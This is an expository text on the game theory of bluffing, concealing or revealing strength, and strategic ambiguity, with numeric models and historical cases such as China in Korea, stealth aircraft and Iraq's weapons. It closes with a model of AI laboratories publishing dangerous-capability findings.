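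The bluffer also benefits when the rival faces a yes-or-no decision. In the lottery contest, the rival can answer a moderate exaggeration with a bit more effort. But in the earlier patent race, where the prize is 100 and research costs each firm 36 a year, a rival that thinks it is one breakthrough behind will quit. Suppose neither firm has made a breakthrough, but one announces that it has. If the rival believes it and quits, the bluffer can expect to finish alone in two years, at a cost of 72, and make 28, compared with an expected 5 in an honest race. Like a true announcement, the lie works only if research is costly enough to make the rival quit.

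Software companies have often announced vaporware, the critics' term for products that arrive very late or never. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao examined the practice in 2001 and concluded that some firms did it on purpose, to keep competitors out of a market. A single missed date is weak evidence of a bluff, because developers are often honestly too optimistic. Unlike military boasts, early announcements can also reduce a firm's sales, because customers who expect a better product soon may stop buying its current one.

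A bluff can also cover a temporary weakness, as when a mantis shrimp threatens intruders while its new shell hardens. Khrushchev's claims may have had a similar purpose, since he was waiting for a smaller, more practical missile to replace the first one. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs, and nobody had attacked it in the meantime.

That would count as a success for the bluff only if the United States might otherwise have attacked, and McNamara's 1961 plan suggests that the country had little wish to. He advised Kennedy not to seek a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He wrote that such a force was almost certainly infeasible, partly because the United States could not expect to destroy Soviet missile submarines at sea, and that trying to build one might provoke an arms race.

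## When to hide strength or pretend to be weak

A sender that is stronger than its rival believes has to choose whether to reveal its strength before it knows whether there will be a war. Revealing it would let the sender demand better terms, but hiding it would leave the rival less prepared if they fought.

### Why a strong state might make a modest demand

Slantchev models this choice in *Feigning Weakness*. The sender demands a share of a prize, and the rival accepts or goes to war. If it goes to war, it can first pay for extra arms. Suppose the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and arming costs the rival another 10. The sender's chance of winning is:

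| | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sender | 70% | 45% |
| Weak sender | 30% | 25% |

Arming costs the rival 10 and is worth 25 against a strong sender but only 5 against a weak one. If the rival thinks the sender is strong with probability *q*, the expected value of arming is 25*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which exceeds 10 when *q* is above 25%. The rival may therefore arm even when it thinks the sender is probably weak.

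A rival would concede up to 65 to avoid a war if it knew the sender was strong, and up to 40 if it knew the sender was weak. At exactly 25% suspicion, the limit is 50.

Suppose the rival starts out thinking that the sender is equally likely to be weak or strong. In the equilibrium that interests Slantchev, a weak sender demands 50, while a strong sender demands 65 two-thirds of the time and 50 otherwise. After a demand of 50, the rival therefore believes there is exactly a 25% chance that the sender is strong, and it accepts. It refuses a demand of 65 half the time, and arms before fighting. A strong sender that demands 65 gets 65 if the rival accepts and 35 if they fight, for an average of 50. It would get the same amount without the risk by demanding 50. A weak sender that demanded 65 would average only 40.

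No surprise attack happens here, because the rival always accepts the modest demand. Now suppose war costs each side only 2. The modest demand falls to 42, and a strong sender would get 43 by fighting even a rival that had armed. It will therefore ask for 42 only if the rival might refuse, because a refusal lets it fight an unprepared rival and get 68. In one possible equilibrium, the rival refuses a quarter of the time, and the modest demand gives a strong sender 48.5 on average. A rival that refuses thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, but its chance against a strong sender is only 30%, and a strong sender benefits from leaving that mistake uncorrected.

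Slantchev finds that strong senders feign weakness less often when surprise is worth more. If a strong sender in the first example would beat an unprepared rival 80% of the time instead of 70%, the rival arms once it puts the chance that a seemingly weak sender is strong above 17%. Only one in five strong senders can then pretend to be weak without prompting the rival to arm, instead of one in three.

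Slantchev also shows that a contest of effort like the one described earlier can create an incentive to hide strength. He names the result after Sun Tzu, who advised, "Pretend to be weak, that he may grow arrogant". The result holds only if the rival would try harder against the strong type than against the weak one. The same condition determines when the abler newcomer in Denter and colleagues' two-type example hides its ability.

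Slantchev suggests that democracies may do worse in crises because public debate reveals whether they are willing to fight. In his view, an unwilling democracy gets worse terms, and a willing one has to run a higher risk of war. The first claim fits the example, where a sender known to be weak gets 40 instead of 50. The second is doubtful, because if debate really revealed that a democracy was willing to fight, it could demand 65 and the rival would concede that without a war.

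### China's secret army in Korea

Slantchev built the model to explain why China hid the army it sent into Korea in 1950. At the end of September, the North Korean army was collapsing, and the United States had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify the country. It looked for signs that China would intervene and saw few. China had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy, and it had not intervened right after the American landing at Inchon, when doing so made the most military sense. China sent warnings through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point it said that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if American troops did not, a modest demand of the sort a weak type would make.

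Chinese soldiers crossed the mountains under orders to hide themselves, their animals and their equipment by day. If aircraft appeared, everyone had to stand still, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. General MacArthur launched his "home by Christmas" offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

The strategist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain, because the UN command might have been content to stop around Pyongyang if China had entered early and openly. Slantchev argues that an army in plain sight would have been exposed to American air power. MacArthur had assured President Truman that if the Chinese tried to intervene, "there would be the greatest slaughter". If the United States had already decided to unify Korea, showing the troops would have put them in danger without preventing the war.

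Slantchev rejects two other explanations that historians have offered. Lebow's 1981 account holds that China's threats were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them, which would make the failure the receiver's. Chen argued in 1994 that China wanted a war, which would mean it had no wish to deter anyone. China's secrecy doesn't show whether Slantchev or Chen is right, because a state that wanted a war would also have hidden its army. The answer depends on whether China's leaders would have been satisfied if the UN forces had stopped. Slantchev calls the idea that they preferred to fight "highly dubious", but leaves the detailed argument to another work.

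### Cautious bids and secret arms

Bidders sometimes feign weakness too. Hörner and Sahuguet (2007), in *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, study contests in which bidders cannot recover all the money they bid, as in a takeover battle or a technology race. One bidder opens with a high or low bid. The rival can quit or match a high opening bid, and if the rival stays in, each makes a final bid without seeing the other's.

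A high opening bid may scare the rival off, but a rival that stays will expect a strong opponent and bid more. A low opening bid won't scare the rival off, but the rival may then bid less. Suppose a strong bidder opens with 10, which makes the rival quit 40% of the time, and winning otherwise costs 50 in total. The average cost is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34. If the strong bidder could also win for 34 by opening low, it would have no reason to prefer either opening.

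In equilibrium, strong bidders choose at random between opening high and opening low. If they always opened high, a low bid would prove weakness, the rival would relax, and a strong bidder would then want to open low. Weak bidders open low, while middling ones bluff with a high bid and drop out if the rival matches it. This resembles the arms race talks described earlier, where the fairly tough players said "Hawk" and the very tough ones hid their toughness by saying "Dove".

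Poker players have the opposite incentives, because someone with a strong hand wants the others to bet more. In the poker model that Hörner and Sahuguet consider closest to theirs, players with the best and worst hands bet high, and those with middling hands bet low.

These models assume that one side has a secret. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains where such secrets come from. In its models, two states start with no private information, decide how much to arm, and then bargain. Each has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its arms, even though this creates a risk of war.

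The earlier dispute over 100, where war was worth 60 to a strong sender and 30 to a weak one, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose the sender can become strong by spending 10 on arms that the rival cannot see. If the rival were sure that the sender had armed, it would offer 60, and the sender could save 10 by not arming. If the rival were sure that the sender had not armed, it would offer 30, and an armed sender could fight and be left with 50. The rival therefore cannot be sure either way in equilibrium. The sender arms 60% of the time and the rival offers 60 two-thirds of the time, so there is a 20% chance that an armed sender gets the low offer and goes to war.

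### Proof that would spoil the plan

If the sender in that example could show its arms, it would always arm, the rival would always offer 60, and they would never fight. Lindsey raises this objection to both theories. Meirowitz and Sartori found that their model becomes peaceful if states can fully reveal their arms. In Slantchev's model, a strong sender that could prove its strength would demand 65 and get it, so it would have no reason to settle for 50.

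Armies and governments have often found easy ways to prove their strength, as the Confederates did at Munfordville. Lindsey therefore asks why a state would hide strength that it could easily prove. He answers that the proof may show the rival how to defend itself.

Suppose everyone knows one plan the sender could use to attack. It would work 40% of the time, or 20% if the rival prepared for it. One sender in ten is strong and has a secret second plan that would work 80% of the time, or 40% if the rival prepared for that plan instead. The other nine are weak and have no second plan worth using. The rival can prepare for only one plan, and war reduces each side's payoff by 6. Any sender can prove its type at no direct loss, and the two sides then settle. In Lindsey's model, that settlement gives a strong sender 40 and a weak one 20.

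In equilibrium, the rival prepares for the known plan 70% of the time. A strong sender that keeps its secret and attacks wins 68% of the time, which is worth 62 after subtracting the damage from the war. It would get only 40 by showing its proof, so it fights.

About two in nine weak senders also fight. The rival may prepare for a secret plan they don't have, and that chance makes fighting worth 20 to them, the same as a settlement. If weak senders never fought, an attack would reveal that the sender was strong, and the rival would always prepare for the second plan. So in Lindsey's model, unlike most others, a war can happen because one side overestimated the other.

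The rival could avoid war by offering about 31 to everyone. But most senders are weak and would settle for 20, so the rival does better by accepting a 30% chance of war. Lindsey finds that war becomes unlikely when surprise is worth very little, because senders then prefer to settle, and when it is worth a great deal, because the rival then makes the generous offer.

The Allies had a secret of this kind in 1944. They had developed floating harbours that let them supply an army in Normandy without capturing a port. The Germans had put their strongest defences around Calais, and would surely have moved some of those defences if they had known about the harbours. In 1945, American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan before using it. They decided against it partly because Japan could have moved prisoners of war near the likely targets or massed its fighters against the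 bombers.

Both decisions were made during a war, so they are better evidence that secrecy can prolong fighting than that it can start it. But they seem typical of how armies use surprise. Barton Whaley studied 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, and in nearly three-quarters of them the attacker hid the direction or place of the attack.

Other secrets keep most of their value when a rival learns them. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria. This helped him get the terms he wanted from Russia, and reading the treaty gave Russia no way to weaken it.

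### Capabilities that stop working once known

Some military capabilities, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, discuss such capabilities, including a way of disabling missiles through a flaw that their owner could fix. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring eventually told the Soviet Union, which took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

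Green and Long's longer study, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), argues that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if it could replace it and if the rival may be unable to respond. Two cases from the early 1980s illustrate the extremes. According to East German intelligence, the United States had an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military command. The programme would have been hard to replace, and the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weakness easily, so the United States kept it secret. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence messages to show that the Soviets were lying about it. The ability to intercept these messages was not unusual, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

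Green and Long's main test in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which they report confirms their predictions. A state can also make its aims known without revealing its methods. CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst who read American statements since 1970 would infer that these submarines were targets. The Soviet Union moved them to protected waters near home (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*). But it is hard to tell how much the statements contributed to this move, because Western tracking was improving and Soviet missiles could by then reach the United States from further away.

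Holmes thinks a state often doesn't have to choose between hiding a weapon and showing it, because it can show what the weapon does without showing how it works, as in a missile test.

A rival that can't counter a capability may still copy it once it is revealed, and so may countries that weren't the intended audience. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between two critics and Green and Long, discusses this risk of technology spreading. The risk weakens the case for revealing a capability just because the main rival is slow to respond.

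*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) treats disclosure as a way to influence what a rival spends. Before showing a capability, a state should ask how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what expense the rival could counter it, and how soon the state itself could take the next step. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. Both were expensive, and neither was much use against the low-flying bombers that the Americans deployed. Mahnken gives no evidence that anyone planned this, but he suggests that a state could reveal dead-end projects on purpose.

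The United States tried to deceive the Soviet Union about its missile defences. In tests that began in 1983, officials planned to blow up the target missile if the interceptor came close enough, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, in 1984, officials removed the explosive and lit up the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because, if discovered, it would have made the rest of American technology look less impressive.

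Mahnken thinks disclosure works better in peacetime than in a crisis, when a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for fighting. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more hopeful about disclosure during crises. They argue that revealing a secret capability can replace military action, make brinkmanship less risky or compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

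### How the United States revealed stealth

Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, are Mahnken's main example of a capability that a state hid and then revealed. The Soviet Union was spending about 15% of its military budget on air defence, roughly as much as on its navy, and the new aircraft threatened to make much of that defence useless.

The US stealth aircraft programme was never completely secret. *Aviation Week* reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for work on an aircraft that could evade radar. On 22 August 1980, Defence Secretary Harold Brown announced a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The announcement, made in an election year, was partly a reply to critics of the decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. The project would also soon need more money than the government could easily hide. But the government kept quiet about the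 F-117, the aircraft it was building with this technology. It entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon did not show it to the public until November 1988.

The Soviets knew that stealth existed, but not how to defeat it. According to Green and Long, the United States allegedly fed them false technical information to keep them from finding out. American intelligence also had a spy, Adolf Tolkachev, in a Soviet radar design bureau. In 1985, American intelligence estimated that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

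Under Green and Long's two tests, the slow Soviet response favoured disclosure, but the difficulty of replacing stealth was a reason for secrecy. Announcing the technology while hiding the details was a sensible compromise. Domestic politics also strongly influenced the timing. The Reagan administration had accused its predecessor of announcing stealth in 1980 for political gain, and it waited until just after the 1988 election to show the F-117.

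After the F-117 stealth aircraft entered service, the Soviet Union increased its air defence budget by 8% a year, which left less for weapons that could threaten the United States. Stealth may not have caused the whole increase, because the United States had also revived the B-1 bomber. The effect of stealth on deterrence is even harder to judge, because nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have been more aggressive.

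Secrecy added perhaps 10–15% to the cost of the second stealth aircraft, the B-2 bomber. The United States also left the F-117 out of its 1986 attack on Libya because Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it. Stealth lost more of its secrecy in 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117 and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia.

### What hiding costs

Strength deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. As Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, said, "There's no deterrence in a black program," meaning a secret one. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, but has not yet told anyone. The real Soviet Union later built a system called Perimetr, which Mahnken compares to the machine in the film, and kept it secret for some time.

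Suppose a state has a secret weapon and thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will attack. The state would lose 100 in an attack if the rival knew about the weapon and 60 if the weapon came as a surprise. If the state keeps the secret, its expected loss is 12. If showing the weapon would cut the chance of attack to 5%, the expected loss would fall to 5 and the state should show it. If showing it would only cut the chance to 15%, the expected loss would rise to 15 and the state should hide it. If the rival could disable the weapon once it knew about it, showing it would leave the chance of attack at 20% and give up the benefit of surprise, so the expected loss would be 20.

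Secret defensive alliances involve the same trade-off. A hidden ally cannot deter an attack, but Slantchev points out that the attacker will not have armed against it or looked for allies of its own. China also gave up deterrence by hiding its strength in 1950, if it really did want the UN forces to stop.

Secrecy can also weaken the capability being hidden. France developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Green and Long describe a similar problem in American war games, where many participants lack clearance for the most secret weapons, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust", and have to trust that they will work.

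A state may recover some of the lost deterrence if it has hidden weapons and then unveiled them before. Mahnken suggests that this record can make rivals suspect it has more, and so act more cautiously. But rivals that only suspect may also prepare for the worst, as the Americans did when they could not count Soviet missiles.

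## Staying ambiguous and speaking to several audiences at once

A state can refuse to reveal whether it has a weapon. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, which may deter attackers without provoking sanctions or an arms race. A North Korean vice minister once told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against North Korea if they reported back home that North Korea already had nuclear weapons.

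### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may be developing advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Only the big power knows how much it would gain from attacking. The small power is probably a normal state, but it may secretly be a "crazy" one that would share its weapons with terrorists.

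Suppose the programme lowers the small power's payoff by 1.8 and works half the time. If attacked, the small power loses 10 if it is unarmed and 1 if it is armed. The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed small power is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and its gain from attacking an armed one is 20 lower. If the big power leaves an armed small power alone, the big power loses 10 if the small power is normal and 30 if it is crazy. One small power in ten is crazy, so the average loss is 12.

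Then 50% of big powers are doves, which would lose by attacking and so never attack. Another 10% are hawks, which have a gain above 8 and would attack even an armed small power. The other 40% are opportunists, which attack only if they think the small power is probably unarmed.

If inspectors always reveal the truth, a small power without weapons faces a 50% chance of attack, so it always tries to arm. If inspectors never come, it tries less often:

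| | Weapons always revealed | Weapons never revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Small power tries to arm | 100% | 60% |
| Small power is armed | 50% | 30% |
| Big power attacks | 30% | 40% |
| Payoff of a normal small power | −4.35 | −4 |
| Payoff of a dove | −6 | −4 |
| Payoff of an opportunist that gains 2 by attacking | −5 | −4 |

In the second column, a 30% chance of meeting weapons deters any big power that would gain less than 2, so 40% of big powers attack. At that rate of attack, the programme is worth exactly what it costs, because weapons save the small power 9 if it is attacked, and 0.4 × 0.5 × 9 = 1.8. A normal small power is therefore willing to arm some of the time and rely on doubt the rest of the time. It can't always rely on doubt, because if small powers never armed, opportunists would know it and attack.

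In one equilibrium, an armed small power stays silent about its weapons because it fears that showing them would make it look crazy, and every type of big power would attack a small power that was both armed and crazy. This fear prevents the unravelling described earlier. The D1 rule supports the big power's inference from a display, since a crazy state values its weapons more in peacetime and so gains more from avoiding a war. But full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and the model doesn't predict which of the two will occur.

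Ambiguity leads to some attacks that the sight of weapons would have prevented. Opportunists that would gain between 2 and 8 make up 30% of big powers, and in 30% of their encounters they attack a small power without knowing that it is armed. These attacks therefore occur in 9% of all encounters. The normal small power still does better under ambiguity in this example because it can avoid paying for the programme. Baliga and Sjöström show that with other numbers, these mistakes can make ambiguity bad for the small power even when it is good for the big one.

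If the programme cost 3, a normal small power wouldn't arm even if inspectors were going to expose it, and the big power would have no reason to tolerate ambiguity.

### Demanding inspections

If the programme cost only 1.2, the small power would always try to arm, with or without inspectors. Cheap talk by the big power can then change what the small power does. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, big powers that would gain between 1 and 6 from attacking send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections. The small power then tries to arm and shows any weapons it gets. All other big powers send a conciliatory message, and the small power responds by keeping inspectors out and trying to arm only 90% of the time.

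The opportunists in the middle accept a greater risk of facing weapons because they need to know whether to attack. Doves and hawks have already decided, so they only want the small power to have fewer weapons. A hawk therefore talks like a dove, as the very tough players did in the arms race described earlier. A conciliatory message is reassuring here only if hawks make up less than about 27% of the hawks and doves combined.

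Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, find that ambiguity is best for both sides only under limited conditions and that inspections usually make peace more likely. In their model, the big power can also pay the small one to disarm, and is more willing to do so when inspectors can tell it what it is paying for. They note that 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, and that the major powers keep urging the few others to join. The treaty's popularity is weaker evidence against ambiguity than it looks, though, because many members may never have wanted nuclear weapons, and Baliga and Sjöström also favour inspections for such countries.

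### A second listener

The small power in this model worries about one potential attacker, but real senders often have several listeners and want to tell them different things. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) ask when a second listener makes cheap talk more honest.

Suppose a firm knows whether it is profitable or struggling. It wants the agency that rates its bonds to think it is profitable, and its union to think it is struggling and ask for less. Neither listener can believe what the firm says in private, because the firm would tell the agency it was profitable and the union it was struggling whatever the truth was.

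Now suppose the firm has to speak to both audiences at once. A good rating is worth 10 to a profitable firm, which plans to borrow, and 4 to a struggling one. Higher wage demands would cost a profitable firm 6 and a struggling one 8. A profitable firm therefore gains 10 − 6 = 4 by saying it is profitable, while a struggling firm would lose 8 − 4 = 4 by making the same claim. Each does best by telling the truth, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

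A second listener can also prevent honest communication, an effect called subversion. If wage demands would cost a profitable firm 12, it would claim in public to be short of money, so no one could rely on its public statements, even if it had a good reason to be honest with the rating agency in private. Diplomats negotiate in private for a similar reason, since public statements may be mere posturing for voters at home.

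In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a sender that would be honest with each listener separately will also be honest with both together. This result depends on the sender having only two types. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) finds cases with three types in which private talk is informative and public talk is not. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* tested such games in the laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a listener changes the communication between a sender and the original listener.

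Sometimes the sender does best by telling both listeners nothing. Suppose a boss will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. The promotion is worth 10 to each of them and a job elsewhere is worth 4. An employee who thinks the chances are even expects 5 from staying, so she stays. If the boss named the winner, the other would leave. A state can likewise benefit from leaving others in doubt about its weapons, if the doubt is enough to deter one enemy but not enough to provoke another.

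### Did Saddam Hussein want to be doubted?

Iraq before 2003 is the best-known candidate for this strategy. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations made lifting sanctions conditional on Iraq giving up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had essentially none left after 1991, but it concealed what it had done and obstructed inspectors for years. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

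Iraq had two audiences. It wanted the UN to think it had disarmed, and it may have wanted Iran, which it had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think it hadn't. Farrell and Gibbons's model may explain why so few people believed Iraq when it denied having weapons. Suppose an end to sanctions was worth 10 to Iraq whether or not it had weapons. If Iran thought Iraq was unarmed, an unarmed Iraq would lose 8 but an armed one would lose only 3, because it could still repel an invasion. If believed, a denial would therefore gain an unarmed Iraq 2 and an armed one 7. Both would deny having weapons, so the denial wouldn't show whether Iraq was armed. Iraq also couldn't easily have given proof to the UN alone, because Iran would have learned the result when the sanctions were lifted.

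The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team under Charles Duelfer, investigated after the invasion and interviewed captured officials. The *Regime Strategic Intent* section of its 2004 report supports the view that Saddam was ambiguous on purpose. It finds that he thought chemical weapons had stopped Iran's offensives in the 1980s and that the threat of them had kept the American-led coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. He regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy and thought that the inspectors' failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran hesitate. He compared inspections to a blow on the wrist that disables a warrior's whole arm, because they would expose Iraq's weakness.

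According to the Acronym Institute, Duelfer said Saddam had explained that he was deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in order to deter Iran. Baliga and Sjöström cite another study based on Iraqi sources, in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt because he feared that would encourage an attack. RFE/RL reported that, according to Duelfer's inspectors, many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure whether Iraq had the weapons until late 2002.

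However, Helfont (2023) reports in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that scholars have since found no sign of such a strategy in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records. Iraq had been telling the world for a decade that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Saddam said the same in private, telling colleagues at a closed meeting in the late 1990s, "We have nothing; not even one screw." The Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew the claim and said that Western news reports had influenced him.

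The Duelfer report contains some of the evidence against its own interpretation. It says that Saddam's main goal was to end the sanctions, and doubt about his weapons made that harder. It also says Iraqi leaders saw Iran as a long-term danger rather than an immediate one between 1998 and 2003. To support the idea of a deterrence policy, it quotes threats to use such weapons, but those threats date from 1990 and 1991, before Iraq got rid of them. It also warns that the officials it relied on feared prosecution, which gave them reasons to shift blame or deny knowledge.

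Iraq's obstruction also has simpler explanations. After the 1991 war, Saddam had put his most trusted security agency in charge of hiding weapons, and the same agency protected him from coups. To account for the earlier deception, he would have had to open the agency to inspectors when American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. According to Helfont, a later CIA review found that analysts took Saddam's refusal as a sign that he had something to hide.

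Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders saw little to gain from being more open. Sanctions would stay in place whether Iraq kept denying or admitted more, because each admission showed that it had lied before. Saddam told his advisers, "We can have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Iraq's leaders also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out their policy, so the country unintentionally sent mixed signals.

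The captured records are better evidence than the interviews because officials produced them before they were captured and had reason to please their interrogators. The records aren't conclusive, since Duelfer said he would not expect to find explicit orders on such a sensitive subject. But Saddam spoke frankly about having no weapons, and it would be odd if he had planned to make others think he had them and never mentioned it. He may have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without setting out to create it.

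Whatever caused the doubt about Iraq's weapons, its effect depended on what type of opponent the United States was. The opportunists in Baliga and Sjöström's main model attack when they think the small power is unarmed, so proof that Iraq had disarmed would only have encouraged them. But Baliga and Sjöström also describe a "tough dove", which would leave an unarmed state alone but might attack an armed one for fear that it was crazy. Suppose a tough dove would lose 2 by attacking an unarmed Iraq, 7 by attacking an armed one, 8 by leaving an armed one alone, and nothing by leaving an unarmed one alone. It would attack only if it thought the chance of weapons was above 67%. If the terrorist attacks of September 2001 raised the loss from leaving an armed Iraq alone from 8 to 12, that threshold would fall to 29%, and a tough dove that put the chance of weapons at 50% would now attack. The Duelfer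 report finds that Saddam never understood how much the September 2001 attacks had changed American attitudes, and that in late 2002 he still thought the United States would not invade.

Scholars disagree about which type the United States was. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into those who think the government mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. On the first view, the United States was a tough dove, and convincing proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. On the second, it was closer to a hawk, and proof might have changed little.

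### A safety warning that a rival can hear

Neither of the two audiences for Iraq's denials could check them, but a message can also have two audiences when nobody doubts that it is true. In Ding's model, an AI laboratory tests its own system and may find a dangerous capability, such as breaking into other people's software. The laboratory can publish the evidence or stay silent, but it cannot fake a finding. Publishing the evidence lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching the software, but it also informs a rival laboratory, which then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

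The warning leaves out how advanced the laboratory is, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Suppose 60% of the laboratories with such a finding are advanced. Speeding up gains the rival 10 if the other laboratory is ahead and nothing if it isn't. Either way, the rival loses 4, which includes the added risk of rushing into a known danger. It therefore wants to speed up if it thinks the sender is more than 40% likely to be ahead. If it hears no warning, it keeps to its planned pace.

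A warning brings the laboratory a benefit *b*, from a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too and from any reward for reporting. Preparing the evidence reduces its payoff by *c*, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 5. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1, because an advanced one has a more valuable lead to protect. If the rival responds to a share *x* of warnings by speeding up, an advanced laboratory warns when *c* is below *b* − 2*x*, and the others warn when *c* is below *b* − *x*. Advanced laboratories therefore warn less often whenever *x* is positive.

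Suppose *b* is 2. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. A warning would then mean a 60% chance that the sender was ahead, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, no advanced laboratory would warn, and the rival would be chasing nobody. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up just often enough to keep its belief at 40%, where it is indifferent:

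0.6(*b* − 2*x*) / [0.6(*b* − 2*x*) + 0.4(*b* − *x*)] = 0.4, which gives *x* = *b*/2.8.

The rival therefore speeds up after 71% of warnings when the benefit is 2, and after 86% when it is 2.4. It always speeds up when the benefit is 2.8 or more.

A larger benefit from reporting tempts more of the advanced laboratories to report, but the rival responds by speeding up more often, which deters some of them. The rival's belief that the sender is ahead stays at 40%. A regulator who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss that each was now more likely to intensify the race. Ding finds that if rivals differ in how much they lose by speeding up, the belief rises a little with the benefit, but less than it would if the rivals' behaviour didn't change.

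### When rewards for warnings do harm

Rewarding laboratories for warnings seems an obvious way to get more of them. Suppose each warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, and a rival that speeds up raises the risk by 4. Suppose also that the safety gain is worth 0.75 to the laboratory, and any further benefit comes from a subsidy. Ding's formulas then give these results for laboratories with a dangerous finding:

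| Subsidy | 0 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit from warning | 0.75 | 1.05 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 4% | 6% | 11% | 14% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 10% | 14% | 26% | 31% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 27% | 38% | 71% | 86% |
| Average change in accident risk (percentage points) | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.02 | +0.09 |

A small subsidy helps because laboratories ignore the harm an accident would do to others, and so warn too rarely. A large subsidy does damage because, once the rival speeds up after more than three-quarters of warnings, the average warning adds more risk than it removes.

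Ding proves that voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely if they are not subsidized. The laboratory would itself suffer from an accident, so it pays for a warning only if it expects the warning to reduce the risk despite the rival's response. This guarantee fails if the laboratory has another reason to warn, such as publicity, or if the rival's haste mainly endangers people whose losses the laboratory ignores.

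A confidential channel to defenders works better than a bigger subsidy in this example. Suppose a public warning has a total benefit of 2 and a secret report has a benefit of 1.8, because it reaches fewer defenders and lowers the risk by only 2.2 points. Advanced laboratories use the public channel only if the expected loss from pursuit is no more than the 0.2 they would give up by reporting secretly. The rival therefore speeds up after 10% of public warnings, instead of 71%. Just over half of the advanced laboratories that report do so in secret, while the others all report publicly.

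With both channels, defenders hear about 37% of dangerous findings instead of 17%, and the average accident risk falls by about 0.9 points instead of 0.02. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 40%. If it were lower, the rival would stop speeding up, and the advanced laboratories would go back to warning in public.

The secret channel must not leak, which may be hard to ensure if many defenders have to patch their software. Ding has no data on how much warnings reduce accidents or how much rivals' haste increases them, so the model can't be used to calculate how large a real subsidy should be.

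### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. The chief executive of its rival OpenAI later called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to its models for cyber defence.

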